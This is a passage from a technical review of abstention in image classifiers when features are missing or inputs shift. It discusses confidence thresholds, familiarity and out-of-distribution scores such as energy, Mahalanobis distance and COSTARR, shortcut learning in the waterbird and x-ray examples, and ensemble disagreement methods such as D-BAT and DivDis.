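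The proof uses the ranking condition in small steps. Let $f$ be the density of the margins. Raising the threshold slightly removes errors and right answers in proportion to

$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

and accuracy rises when the ratio for errors is larger. If the mean margin is positive, the cut at $-\tau$ lies further from the mean than the cut at $\tau$. Left-log-concavity then ensures that the threshold removes errors at the faster rate. If the mean is negative, it removes right answers at the faster rate.

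The table gives accuracies for two normal distributions of margins, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Confidence threshold | Mean margin 0.25 | Mean margin −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 88% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| 98% | 76.6% | 23.4% |

This fits the photographs of blond men, where accuracy started below 50% and fell as the threshold rose. It also explains how average accuracy can rise at the same time, since the mean margin across all photographs is positive.

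The theorem can't explain the worked example, in which accuracy without the feature starts at 60% and falls. That fall requires an asymmetric distribution with a long tail of confident errors. Jones and colleagues found such tails in the worst groups of the bird and x-ray datasets. Accuracy in both groups started above 50%, rose at first, and then fell as the threshold increased. The researchers extended the theorem to some asymmetric distributions but left this case as an open question. So a high threshold may not help a group even if its accuracy starts above 50%.

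They also derived a condition that a threshold must meet for the worst group to do at least as well as under the random baseline at every coverage. When all the groups start above 50% accuracy, the density of completely unsure answers, those with a margin of zero, must be higher in the worst group by at least the ratio of the error rates. In the worked example, the error rates are 40% and 5%, so these answers would have to be at least eight times as common on inputs without the feature. A classifier that treats absence as evidence is unlikely to produce that many.

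### Equalising accuracy before abstaining

If abstention widens existing differences between groups, one option is to try to remove those differences during training. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average over all examples. This method needs group labels only during training.

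The resulting networks had much more similar accuracies across groups. With the same kind of confidence threshold, accuracy in the worst group rose on all five datasets at about the rate of the random baseline, falling slightly short of it for the birds and the x-rays. Accuracy generally rose in the other groups too, but it dropped in two groups of sentence pairs at very low coverage, where fewer than 1% of a group's inputs still got an answer. Jones and colleagues checked the 20 most confident examples from these two groups and found that 17 had wrong labels.

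The method equalises accuracy and does not directly adjust confidence, but the margin distributions also became more alike. This suggests that the threshold failed mostly because of the classifier. Changing the cut-off on the original networks could not have had the same effect, because it does not change how they rank examples by confidence.

A developer has to know which groups matter before training in this way. Ordinary training still leaves the problem in place, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) confirmed for networks that had learned shortcuts. These networks often overfit, reaching perfect accuracy on minority groups in the training data but doing poorly on the same groups in new data, so a developer could not have detected the problem from training accuracy.

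### Satellite images under cloud and noise

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of thresholds under shift. The researchers took 16 encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on the features from each one, using four collections of satellite and aerial photographs. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Cloud, the closest of these to a missing feature, affected about 20% of the pixels at the lowest level and the whole image at the highest.

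At each severity level, Lehmann and colleagues rejected the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence and measured how much accuracy improved. As severity increased, the average gain shrank towards zero. It fell slightly below zero for one encoder under cloud and for three under sensor noise, where the rejected answers were right more often than the accepted ones. They conclude that one cannot detect this kind of shift from a model's own confidence.

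Part of the decline is arithmetic. If a classifier has accuracy $a$, rejecting 10% of its answers can raise accuracy to $a/0.9$ at best, a gain of $a/9$. Average accuracy fell so far that even a perfect ranking would have gained little. The gap averaged over all coverage levels is a fairer comparison, because a random ordering would produce an average gap of $-a\log a$. The last column of the table applies this formula to the mean accuracies, which gives an upper limit for the average over encoders and datasets.

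| Test images | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain | Average gap | Average gap with random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | at most 0.15 |
| cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | at most 0.37 |
| cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | at most 0.28 |

Under moderate cloud, many wrong answers probably still had lower confidence than right ones, though less reliably than on clean images. Under complete cloud, ranking answers by confidence may have been little better than ordering them at random.

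The 10% rule would have been inadequate even with a perfect ranking. At 15% accuracy, a system has to decline at least 85% of its inputs to avoid errors, and this rule always declines only 10%. A fixed confidence threshold can decline more inputs as images get worse, but only if confidence falls. In a separate analysis of corrupted images, Lehmann and colleagues counted wrong answers with more than 90% confidence on images whose features had moved further than the median. These errors, all of which a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted, made up 9.9% of all test inputs on average.

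The share was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption, so they gave the classifier less evidence that something was wrong. This is a correlation across 15 encoders that also differ in architecture and size, and one encoder with very stable features was the least over-confident. The study kept the encoders fixed, and fine-tuning them might change the result.

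### Where thresholds still work

Confidence thresholds work well when new inputs resemble the training data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. Rejecting the 1,000 answers with the lowest softmax confidence removed 425 of those errors, or 60%, along with 6% of the correct answers. The error rate among the remaining answers was 3.1%, down from 7.1%. Among the 5,000 most confident answers, only 8 were wrong.

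Gogulapati also tried adding a simple measure of how far an image's features were from those typical of the predicted class, but this lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.924 to 0.881. Despite the system's name, all the test images were clean, so the results don't show how either score behaves when features are missing. They also come from a single training run.

Evidence on whether abstention works when inputs change is mixed. Jones and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues among studies in which abstention can improve accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. Lehmann and colleagues cite the same benchmark for the finding that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. Both can be true, because a threshold needs confidence scores that rank inputs usefully, and temperature scaling mostly preserves the existing ranking. In Ortiz's more recent experiment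 with shortened videos, a threshold still worked, though it reduced coverage somewhat.

When inputs come from one stable source, a threshold can carry a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati fixed a set of candidate thresholds in advance and tested them on 1,000 labelled images that the network had not trained on. At one threshold, the network answered 845 images and got 15 wrong (1.8%). After allowing for chance and for the number of thresholds tested, the upper bound on the true error rate was 4.0%, which met the 5% target. On the test images, the network answered 84.8% at this threshold and got 2.1% of those wrong. With only 250 labelled images, the guarantee required a stricter threshold, and the share answered fell to 70.8%.

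Such a guarantee limits the average error rate for one mix of inputs. The threshold in the worked example gives an error rate of 4.3%, so with enough labelled data it could also meet a 5% target, even though 32 of the classifier's 52 answers on inputs without the feature are wrong.

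## Detecting that familiar features are absent

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so a threshold on it ignores everything else the network has computed. A familiarity score measures how strongly an input activates the features the network learned in training, and a system can abstain when this score is low. If a feature is missing, the score should drop, even when the classifier still prefers one label by a wide margin.

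### Four scores

Let $h$ be the activations in the last layer before the logits, so that the logit of class $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The table gives the formulas for four common scores. In the last one, $\mu_k$ is the average of $h$ over the training examples of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance of $h$.

| Score | Formula | What it keeps that softmax discards |
|---|---|---|
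| largest logit | $\max_k z_k$ | how much evidence there is for the top label |
| energy score | $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | how much evidence there is for all the labels together |
| activation norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$ | how active the features are, whatever their weights |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | $\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$ | which combination of features is active |

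The first two are closely related to softmax confidence, whose logarithm is the largest logit minus the energy score:

$$\log p_{\max} = \max_k z_k - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The wolf in the snow from the earlier example has a largest logit of 14 and an energy score of 14.0025, while the empty snowfield has 6 and 6.0025. The largest logit minus the energy score is −0.0025 for both images, so their softmax confidence is the same. A threshold of 10 on either quantity would accept the wolf and reject the snowfield.

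The Mahalanobis distance, which is small for familiar inputs, scales each deviation by how much that feature usually varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features both average 4 in a class, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If only the first drops to 2, the squared distance is 1, but if only the second does, it is 16. A feature that was often missing in training varies widely, so its loss barely increases the distance. This prevents some false abstentions on patients without a drain, but it also keeps the system from detecting that the drain is missing when its classifier depends on it.

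The same weighting can hide objects added to an image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on images with foreign objects such as ink marks. On photographs of skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The colour differences lay mostly along directions in which the training activations varied a lot.

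### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) hypothesize in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that a low maximum logit is a good sign of a new class mainly because known features are absent, not because the network detects new ones. A network has detectors for the features that helped it in training. An object from a new class activates fewer of them, so fewer positive terms enter the sum for each class, and the largest logit drops.

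A network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 had about 10 activations above 1 on average for images from those six classes, compared with about 6 for images from the other four. The new classes activated fewer features at every threshold except the very lowest.

A second experiment tested whether the missing activations belong to the object or to its surroundings. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes, birds and dogs, and held out seven others. They then blurred the object in each test image, left the background sharp, and recorded how each activation changed. Features whose activity falls when the object is blurred respond to something in the object, while those whose activity rises respond to its absence.

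Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for a given class, so there are four combinations. For one image of a new object, the researchers compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution for known objects. The table shows how much each kind of feature lowered the logit.

| Activity when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Drop in the logit |
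|---|---|---|
| falls | positive | 6.232 |
| rises | negative | 1.114 |
| rises | positive | 0.050 |
| falls | negative | 0.130 |

The first row, which accounts for 83% of the total, covers features that the class normally has but this image lacked. The second row covers features that are normally inactive when the object is present and whose activity counts against the class. The other two kinds of feature contributed very little.

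Of the 857 images of new objects, this one had the lowest maximum logit, so it shows the effect most clearly. But features of the first kind accounted for nearly all the variation in the score across all 857 images. The split excludes features that blurring barely changed, such as those that respond only to the background.

If the hypothesis is right, these scores should work better on inputs with missing features than on new objects, because they respond directly to absence. Dietterich and Guyer checked this with the blurred images. The largest logit separated known objects from new ones with an AUROC of 0.671 when the known objects were sharp, but only 0.540 when they were blurred. By this score, known objects without their features looked almost as unfamiliar as new ones. Abstaining on such inputs is useful when too little evidence remains to give a label, but unnecessary when enough remains,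 as in the multi-view model of Lei and colleagues, where a threshold on the largest logit could reject up to half of the single-feature inputs.

In five tests with new classes, the AUROC of the largest logit was only 0.005 to 0.033 higher than that of softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, training on 80 additional classes raised it much more, from 0.757 to 0.886, since a network with more specific features has more features that can be missing.

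The evidence on activation norms is less consistent. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) notes that some studies found smaller norms for new objects and others found larger ones, depending on the network. A rule that treats inputs with weak activations as unfamiliar may therefore fail on a different network.

### New objects with familiar features

A new object that shares features with a known class doesn't lower the score much. In the blurring experiment, the new objects that were hardest to detect activated the familiar features more strongly than known objects did on average. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call this the familiarity trap in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*. One of their examples is a poisonous mushroom that resembles an edible species in the training data.

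Lang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of 745 bird species and tested them on new species from the same genera. The largest logit separated known from new species with an AUROC of only 0.68. For networks trained on 1,501 insect species, the AUROC was 0.75. More distantly related species were mostly easier to detect, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than distantly related animals. The researchers suggest that this may be because plants often appear in the background of the training photographs.

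Dietterich and Guyer describe a related failure in which an image contains a known object next to a new one. The known object activates all its usual features, so the new one goes unnoticed.

### Water without a waterbird

The lone correlate is harder to detect, because the classifier may use the remaining familiar feature to choose the label. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They controlled how often each kind of bird appeared on its usual background, then tested the networks on photographs of water and land with no bird. For comparison, they also tested them on ordinary OOD images, such as house numbers and unrelated scenes. The table shows FPR95 for the energy score, so lower is better.

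| Training birds on their usual background | Scenes without a bird | Ordinary OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.89% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.22% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.39% | 51.3% |

At the strongest correlation, a threshold that accepted 95% of the bird photographs also accepted about three quarters of the empty scenes. On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, so the label depended largely on the background.

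These results support the link with the shortcut, but less firmly than the first and last rows alone suggest. Nearly all the increase for empty scenes occurs between 50% and 70%, and results varied by 12 or 13 points between training runs. At 50%, the background does not predict the label, yet the system still accepted six in ten empty scenes. Land and water are familiar from training whether or not they predict the label.

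The trend was clearer in a test with coloured digits. The networks learned to tell 0 from 1 on coloured backgrounds, and the unfamiliar inputs were other digits on the same colours. As the link between colour and digit grew stronger, FPR95 rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and then to 30.5%.

Ming and colleagues also compared scores. The Gram score, for example, multiplies pairs of activations within each layer and checks whether the products fall in the range seen in training. The next table gives FPR95 for the bird classifier at a correlation of 70% and for a classifier that labels hair as grey or not. In the second classifier's training data, most people with grey hair were men, and its lone-correlate images show bald men.

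| Score | Scenes without a bird | Ordinary OOD, bird classifier | Bald men | Ordinary OOD, hair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| energy score | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram score | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

The Mahalanobis and Gram scores reject almost every ordinary OOD image, but they are only somewhat better than softmax confidence on the scenes without a bird, and hardly better on bald men. A developer who tested a detector only on ordinary OOD images would not discover this.

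The Mahalanobis distance did much worse in Dietterich and Guyer's tests, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.63, compared with 0.995 for the bird classifier on ordinary OOD images. This is probably because Dietterich and Guyer took new classes from the same collections as the known ones, whereas the ordinary OOD images here came from other collections and differed in every respect. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) warns that a score can separate two collections of images without considering the objects in them. It proposes a simple check: apply the score to regions that contain no object. The AUROC there should be 0.5, and any other value means that the score depends on the background.

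More recent work has improved the detection of scenes without birds. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) used features from a pretrained network without fine-tuning it on the bird images. Scoring images by their distance to the nearest training example gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.623 for softmax confidence and 0.622 for the largest logit. Fine-tuning on the bird images generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features. A broadly trained network probably already represents whether a bird is present, and training it on two kinds of bird whose backgrounds help identify them may weaken that information.

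Zohrabi and colleagues also proposed a method that describes each class by several average feature vectors. It classifies the training examples by their nearest class average, then computes separate averages for the misclassified ones. A waterbird on land can then be close to one of its class's averages, so the system is less likely to reject it for lacking water. Over five datasets, the method had a mean AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for the nearest-example distance. None of the twelve scores they tested had an AUROC above 0.62 on bald men.

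In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) train the network itself to produce small activations for background regions of the training images, which they use as examples of unfamiliar input. This improved results on standard benchmarks.

### Why a background alone can produce high confidence

Ming and colleagues proved that a classifier can be highly confident about an input that contains nothing of either class. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 for a share $\eta$ of inputs and −1 for the rest. The animal's features follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_{\text{inv}}$. The background features $z_e$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ in each direction. Here $e$ is the environment, such as the region where the photographs come from. The animal's features relate to the label in the same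 way in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary.

One might hope that training on several environments would teach a classifier to ignore the background. But if there are no more environments than background features, and their means are linearly independent, some direction $p$ in the background satisfies

$$\frac{p\cdot\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad\text{for every environment } e$$

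with $\beta$ greater than zero. The quantity $p\cdot z_e$ is then equally good evidence in all the training environments. A method that keeps only evidence which holds in every environment has no reason to discard it, and the best classifier gives it a weight of $2\beta$.

Now take an input whose other features provide no evidence for either class, such as a boat on water. The classifier's probability for label 1 depends on the background alone:

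$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(2\beta\,p\cdot z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}}$$

The theorem states that for any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, some background produces exactly that confidence, namely one with

$$p\cdot z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c(1-\eta)}{\eta(1-c)}$$

An ordinary background can be enough to produce high confidence. If the labels are equally common, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, then $p\cdot z_e$ averages 2 for class 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Confidence of 99% requires a value of only 1.15, which about 80% of class 1 backgrounds exceed. If the link between background and label were weaker, fewer backgrounds would produce 99% confidence.

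The theorem proves only that such inputs exist, and any linear classifier that uses the background has them. The condition under which training on several environments fails to remove the problem is more interesting. The theorem also covers only the classifier's probabilities. A distance score might still detect the boat, because in the same model the boat has none of the bird features that both classes normally have.

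### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no such score is reliable. A distance score measures whether an input's activations are unusual, and a logit-based score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to give. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

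In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The activations for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. To recognise cats, the network only had to tell them from vehicles, so it had no need to learn what distinguishes them from dogs.

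*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that if all the training images come from one domain, such as x-rays, a network that keeps only the information it needs for the labels will discard whatever marks an image as an x-ray. The proof applies to an idealised network, and a real one may keep some of this information.

Li and colleagues identify a second source of error. Even when some activations differ, a distance score also includes those that don't. Suppose a missing feature moves an input three standard deviations from its class average. Squared distance on that feature alone separates incomplete inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.97. Including 99 independent, unaffected features lowers the AUROC to about 0.67, because their random variation hides the change.

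Li and colleagues measured both kinds of error by training a simple linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar activations and treating the errors it still made as irreducible. They also restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for each kind of unfamiliar image, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one collection of images made the score worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings with text, documents and images. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that had seen only familiar data matched it.

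Scores based on logits are also unreliable on ordinary photographs that show several known objects, which produce high uncertainty because more than one label is right. On these photographs, the scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Larger models improve detection only slowly. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier still had an error of more than 5% on a difficult test. Combining distances with logits did not reliably help.

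The dog test shows that a network can lack the information a detector needs. But calling the remaining error irreducible overstates the evidence, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Jaeger and colleagues' objection also applies, since abstention should depend on whether the prediction is likely to be wrong, not on where the input came from. Li and colleagues themselves say that when a change doesn't alter the correct label, a model that still classifies the input correctly is often preferable to one that flags the change.

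### Recovering what the classifier discards

Some methods try to recover information that the last layer of a network ignores. Rabinowitz and colleagues base their method on what they call the attenuation hypothesis. For each class, many features have a weight near zero, so an unusual pattern in those features hardly affects that class's logit, even though it may show that the input is unfamiliar.

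Their score, COSTARR, uses the activations both before and after weighting. For the predicted class $m$, it joins the raw activations $h$ and the products $w_{m,i}h_i$ into one long vector $c_m$. It then compares the direction of this vector with the average $\bar{c}_m$ for correctly classified training examples of that class:

$$S = \lambda_m \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c_m\cdot\bar{c}_m}{\lVert c_m\rVert\,\lVert\bar{c}_m\rVert}\right)$$

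Here $\lambda_m$ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one ImageNet class, the average largest logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369, a much wider gap in proportion.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks on four collections of unfamiliar images. They measured accuracy with a threshold chosen on separate data, counting both correct labels for known images and correct rejections of unknown ones. COSTARR beat the next-best method in all 20 combinations of network and collection, by 0.001 to 0.053. The largest logit did worse than softmax confidence in 18 of the 20. This may be partly because the measure also penalises wrong labels on known images, which softmax confidence is good at catching.

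Tests of the separate parts give mixed support to the hypothesis. On one collection, with an older network, using only the weighted activations scored 0.365, using only the raw activations scored 0.681, and using both scored 0.690. With a recent network, the scores were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.809. The raw activations contain useful information, but adding the weighted ones to them barely raised the scores.

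This partly answers Li and colleagues. COSTARR can use a difference that the network represents and the classifier ignores, but it can't help with the dogs if the activations for dogs and cats are nearly the same.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, use a type of network whose whole computation on an image can be summarised as one linear map, and they measure how much of the input image that map fails to account for. Adding this measure to a familiarity score cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks, although the average AUROC over eight benchmarks rose only from 93.9% to 94.6%. Because the measure detects content that the map doesn't account for, it may miss a cropped x-ray, which contains nothing new.

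### When absence defines the class

The familiarity hypothesis concerns classes that have features of their own. The blurring experiment used only object classes, and features that respond to absence and count in favour of a class contributed almost nothing. For a class such as "no collapse", these features can be the main evidence. When they are, hiding the collapse makes the image look more familiar.

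In the two-feature example, suppose the logit for "no collapse" is $6 - 10x_1 - 2x_2$ and the logit for "collapse" is fixed at 0, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicate whether the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung are visible. When both are visible, the logits are −6 and 0, so the largest is 0. When both are outside the frame, the largest logit is 6, the same as for a healthy patient. A system that abstains when the largest logit is low would be more likely to accept the cropped image than the complete one.

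A distance score can do better when part of the evidence is still visible. If healthy lungs average 0 on both features, with a standard deviation of 0.2, an untreated collapse with a clear edge is five standard deviations from that average. Its squared distance of 25 makes it easy to detect, even though the softmax confidence in "no collapse" is 98.2%. But if the network has learned only a weak response to the edge, say 0.2 instead of 1, the squared distance is 1, which is common among healthy patients.

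Every score in this section except Sivaprasad and Fritz's depends only on the network's activations, so none of the others can work when neither feature is visible. If cropped x-rays of collapsed lungs and ordinary x-rays of healthy lungs produce the same distribution of activations, they also produce the same distribution of scores, and the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the formula. A threshold that rejects half of the cropped x-rays would also reject half of the healthy ones. To tell the two apart, a system needs information that the activations don't contain, such as a record that the scanner cut off part of the lung.

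## Disagreement among models as a warning

Two x-rays that produce the same activations in one network may produce different activations in a second network that has learned other features. When several networks trained for the same task disagree on an input, their disagreement is a reason to abstain.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Several models can fit the training data equally well but give different answers to a new input. The resulting uncertainty about the label is called epistemic, and the right additional data can reduce it. A label can also be uncertain because the input doesn't settle it, and more training examples of the same kind don't reduce this aleatoric uncertainty.

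An ensemble gives an estimate of each. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two labels it ranges from 0, when one label is certain, to 0.693, when both are equally likely. If $M$ members give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average is $\bar p$, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D$$

The members' average entropy estimates the aleatoric part. The remainder $D$ is the disagreement, which is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in selective prediction and OOD detection.

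| Probability of A from two members | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the first row, either model alone would pass a confidence threshold of 90%, but their average does not. In the second row, the average passes, even if both models are wrong. The third row has the same average as the first, but the input doesn't give either model enough evidence, so a second x-ray may help. In the first row, a radiologist might be able to decide from the existing image.

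Developers commonly turn such a score into a rejection rule by computing it on held-out ordinary inputs and declining any new input whose score is above the 95th percentile. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) describe this rule in *Unified uncertainty calibration* and object that it uses epistemic uncertainty in isolation. With $D$ as the score, it would accept the third row, where the answer is a coin toss. A threshold on the average confidence declines both the first and third rows.

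Researchers also dispute whether $D$ measures ignorance. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) compares two observers of a coin. One thinks every degree of bias is equally likely. The other is sure that the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. The second observer has narrowed the bias to two possibilities, yet $D$ is 0.693, the maximum, for that observer and only 0.193 for the first. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the measure's flaws. The flaw matters less for missing features, because there the aim is to catch confident disagreement between models, which a threshold on a single network misses. A more serious problem, based on a finding the same paper cites, is that existing estimates of $D$ become nearly random when the labels are noisy.

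### When the members split

Removing a feature can make the members of an ensemble disagree if some depend on that feature and others don't. In the two-feature example, the drain and the edge of the collapsed lung are each 1 when visible and 0 otherwise. If one member gives the drain a weight of 12 and the edge a weight of 0, another has these weights reversed, and both have a bias of −6, they agree with 99.75% confidence on complete inputs. For an untreated patient, who has a visible edge but no drain, the first predicts "no collapse" and the second "collapse", each with 99.75% confidence, so the average is 50% and $D$ is 0.676.

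If both members depend on the drain, both predict "no collapse" and $D$ is zero. The same happens with any pair of members when the drain and the edge are both outside the frame. Even when a small minority of members depend on the edge, they may not lower the average confidence enough to make the system abstain. If nine of ten members depend on the drain and one on the edge, the average confidence in "no collapse" is 89.8%, just below a threshold of 90%. If 19 of 20 depend on the drain, it is 94.8%, so the system answers.

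Different random starts can produce the necessary variety. They do so in the multi-view model, and some pixel subsets were enough for one image network but not for its retrained copy, which suggests something similar happens in practice. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles improved accuracy when all the features in the data were equally simple and predictive, but not when one feature was simpler than the rest.

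Varying the training setup doesn't easily remove the simplicity bias. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports that changing the architecture, hyperparameters or random seed had no effect on it. Shah and colleagues started training from a mixture of random weights and the weights of a network that already used complex features. When at most half of the mixture came from that network, the trained network still used only the simple feature.

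Ensemble members that share a shortcut can still disagree when it is missing. Wimmer and colleagues sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and coloured the training images red, green or blue by class. They trained three networks on these images, then tested them on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes. The networks were almost fully confident, yet they chose different classes for most of the zeros. Networks trained without colour disagreed completely on only a few zeros, although the zeros were just as new to them.

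Since the colour identified every training image, all three networks had probably learned it. They probably disagreed because nothing in training determined how a network should respond to an image without colour, so each network's answer depended on its random start. In the x-ray classifier, by contrast, every member learns from training to associate a missing drain with "no collapse".

Disagreement can also become a weaker warning. The networks disagreed less when a single coloured pixel replaced the full colouring, and when every training image had the pixel, they began to agree again later in training. On uncoloured digits from 1 to 9, the ensemble trained with full colour was right only 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Wimmer and colleagues plot disagreement only for the least certain fifth of these answers, where it was high. Declining to give those answers would not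 make the system safe, because even if all of them were wrong, 49% of the rest would be too.

### Training members to disagree

If random starts don't produce enough variety, developers can use a training objective that requires the models to agree on the labelled training data but differ on a separate set of unlabelled inputs.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their version D-BAT. It trains a first network as usual, then trains a second with an extra penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled input. With two labels, if the networks give label 1 the probabilities $p$ and $q$, the penalty is

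$$-\log\big(p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels, one drawn independently from each network, differ. The penalty is 3.92 if both networks assign a label 99% probability, and 0.02 if one assigns it 99% and the other 1%.

Suppose colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, and the first network uses colour. The unlabelled data consists of the combinations missing from training, in which colour and shape predict different labels. A second network that fits the training data but disagrees with the first on the unlabelled data has to use shape. Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for two binary features. The proof requires unlabelled data with new combinations of the features.

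DivDis, the method of Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Its objective is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on unlabelled data, which is zero when their predictions are independent. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't satisfy the objective by always predicting the same label.

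DivDis trains its heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones, because two heads can give opposite answers while using the same feature. For example, a head that reverses every answer of a background detector still depends on the background. If all four combinations of bird type and background are equally common, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background agree on half the images, and their mutual information is zero. Two opposite background heads have a mutual information of 0.693 nats, the same as two identical ones.

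The table compares accuracy on datasets where a shortcut predicted every training label. Both methods used two members.

| Task | Shortcut | Method | Without forced disagreement | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten coloured digits | colour | D-BAT | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| coat or dress, joined to a digit | digit | D-BAT | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| car or truck, joined to a digit | digit | D-BAT | 50.0% | 73.3% |
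| waterbird or landbird, worst group | background | DivDis | 34.8% | 82.4% |

These improvements are large, but they are for the better of the two members answering every input, so they don't show how well disagreement works for abstention. Picking that member also takes some labelled examples, and for DivDis, Lee and colleagues asked for labels on the 16 unlabelled inputs where the heads differed most. Picking the better of two ordinarily trained networks gave only 36.0% on the birds, so the gain came from the forced disagreement. The method doesn't always beat the alternatives. On the photographs of blond and dark hair, where the shortcut was weaker, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A method that gives misclassified examples more weight reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them.

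Lee and colleagues choose inputs for labelling by summing the differences between the heads' answers, and this sum could also be a rejection score. Suppose one head uses the bird and is always right, the other uses the background, and half the birds are in an unusual place. Abstaining whenever the heads differ avoids all the background head's errors but halves coverage, while the bird head alone would answer every input correctly. So when the preferred feature is missing and other evidence remains, it is better to use disagreement to find the right model than to keep abstaining because of it.

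Pagliardini and colleagues tested confidence on unfamiliar images. They trained four networks on five classes from CIFAR-10, used the other five classes as unlabelled data, and tested on images from CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble classified many of these images with over 90% confidence, while the D-BAT ensemble's confidence mostly stayed below 70%. The D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate on the known classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

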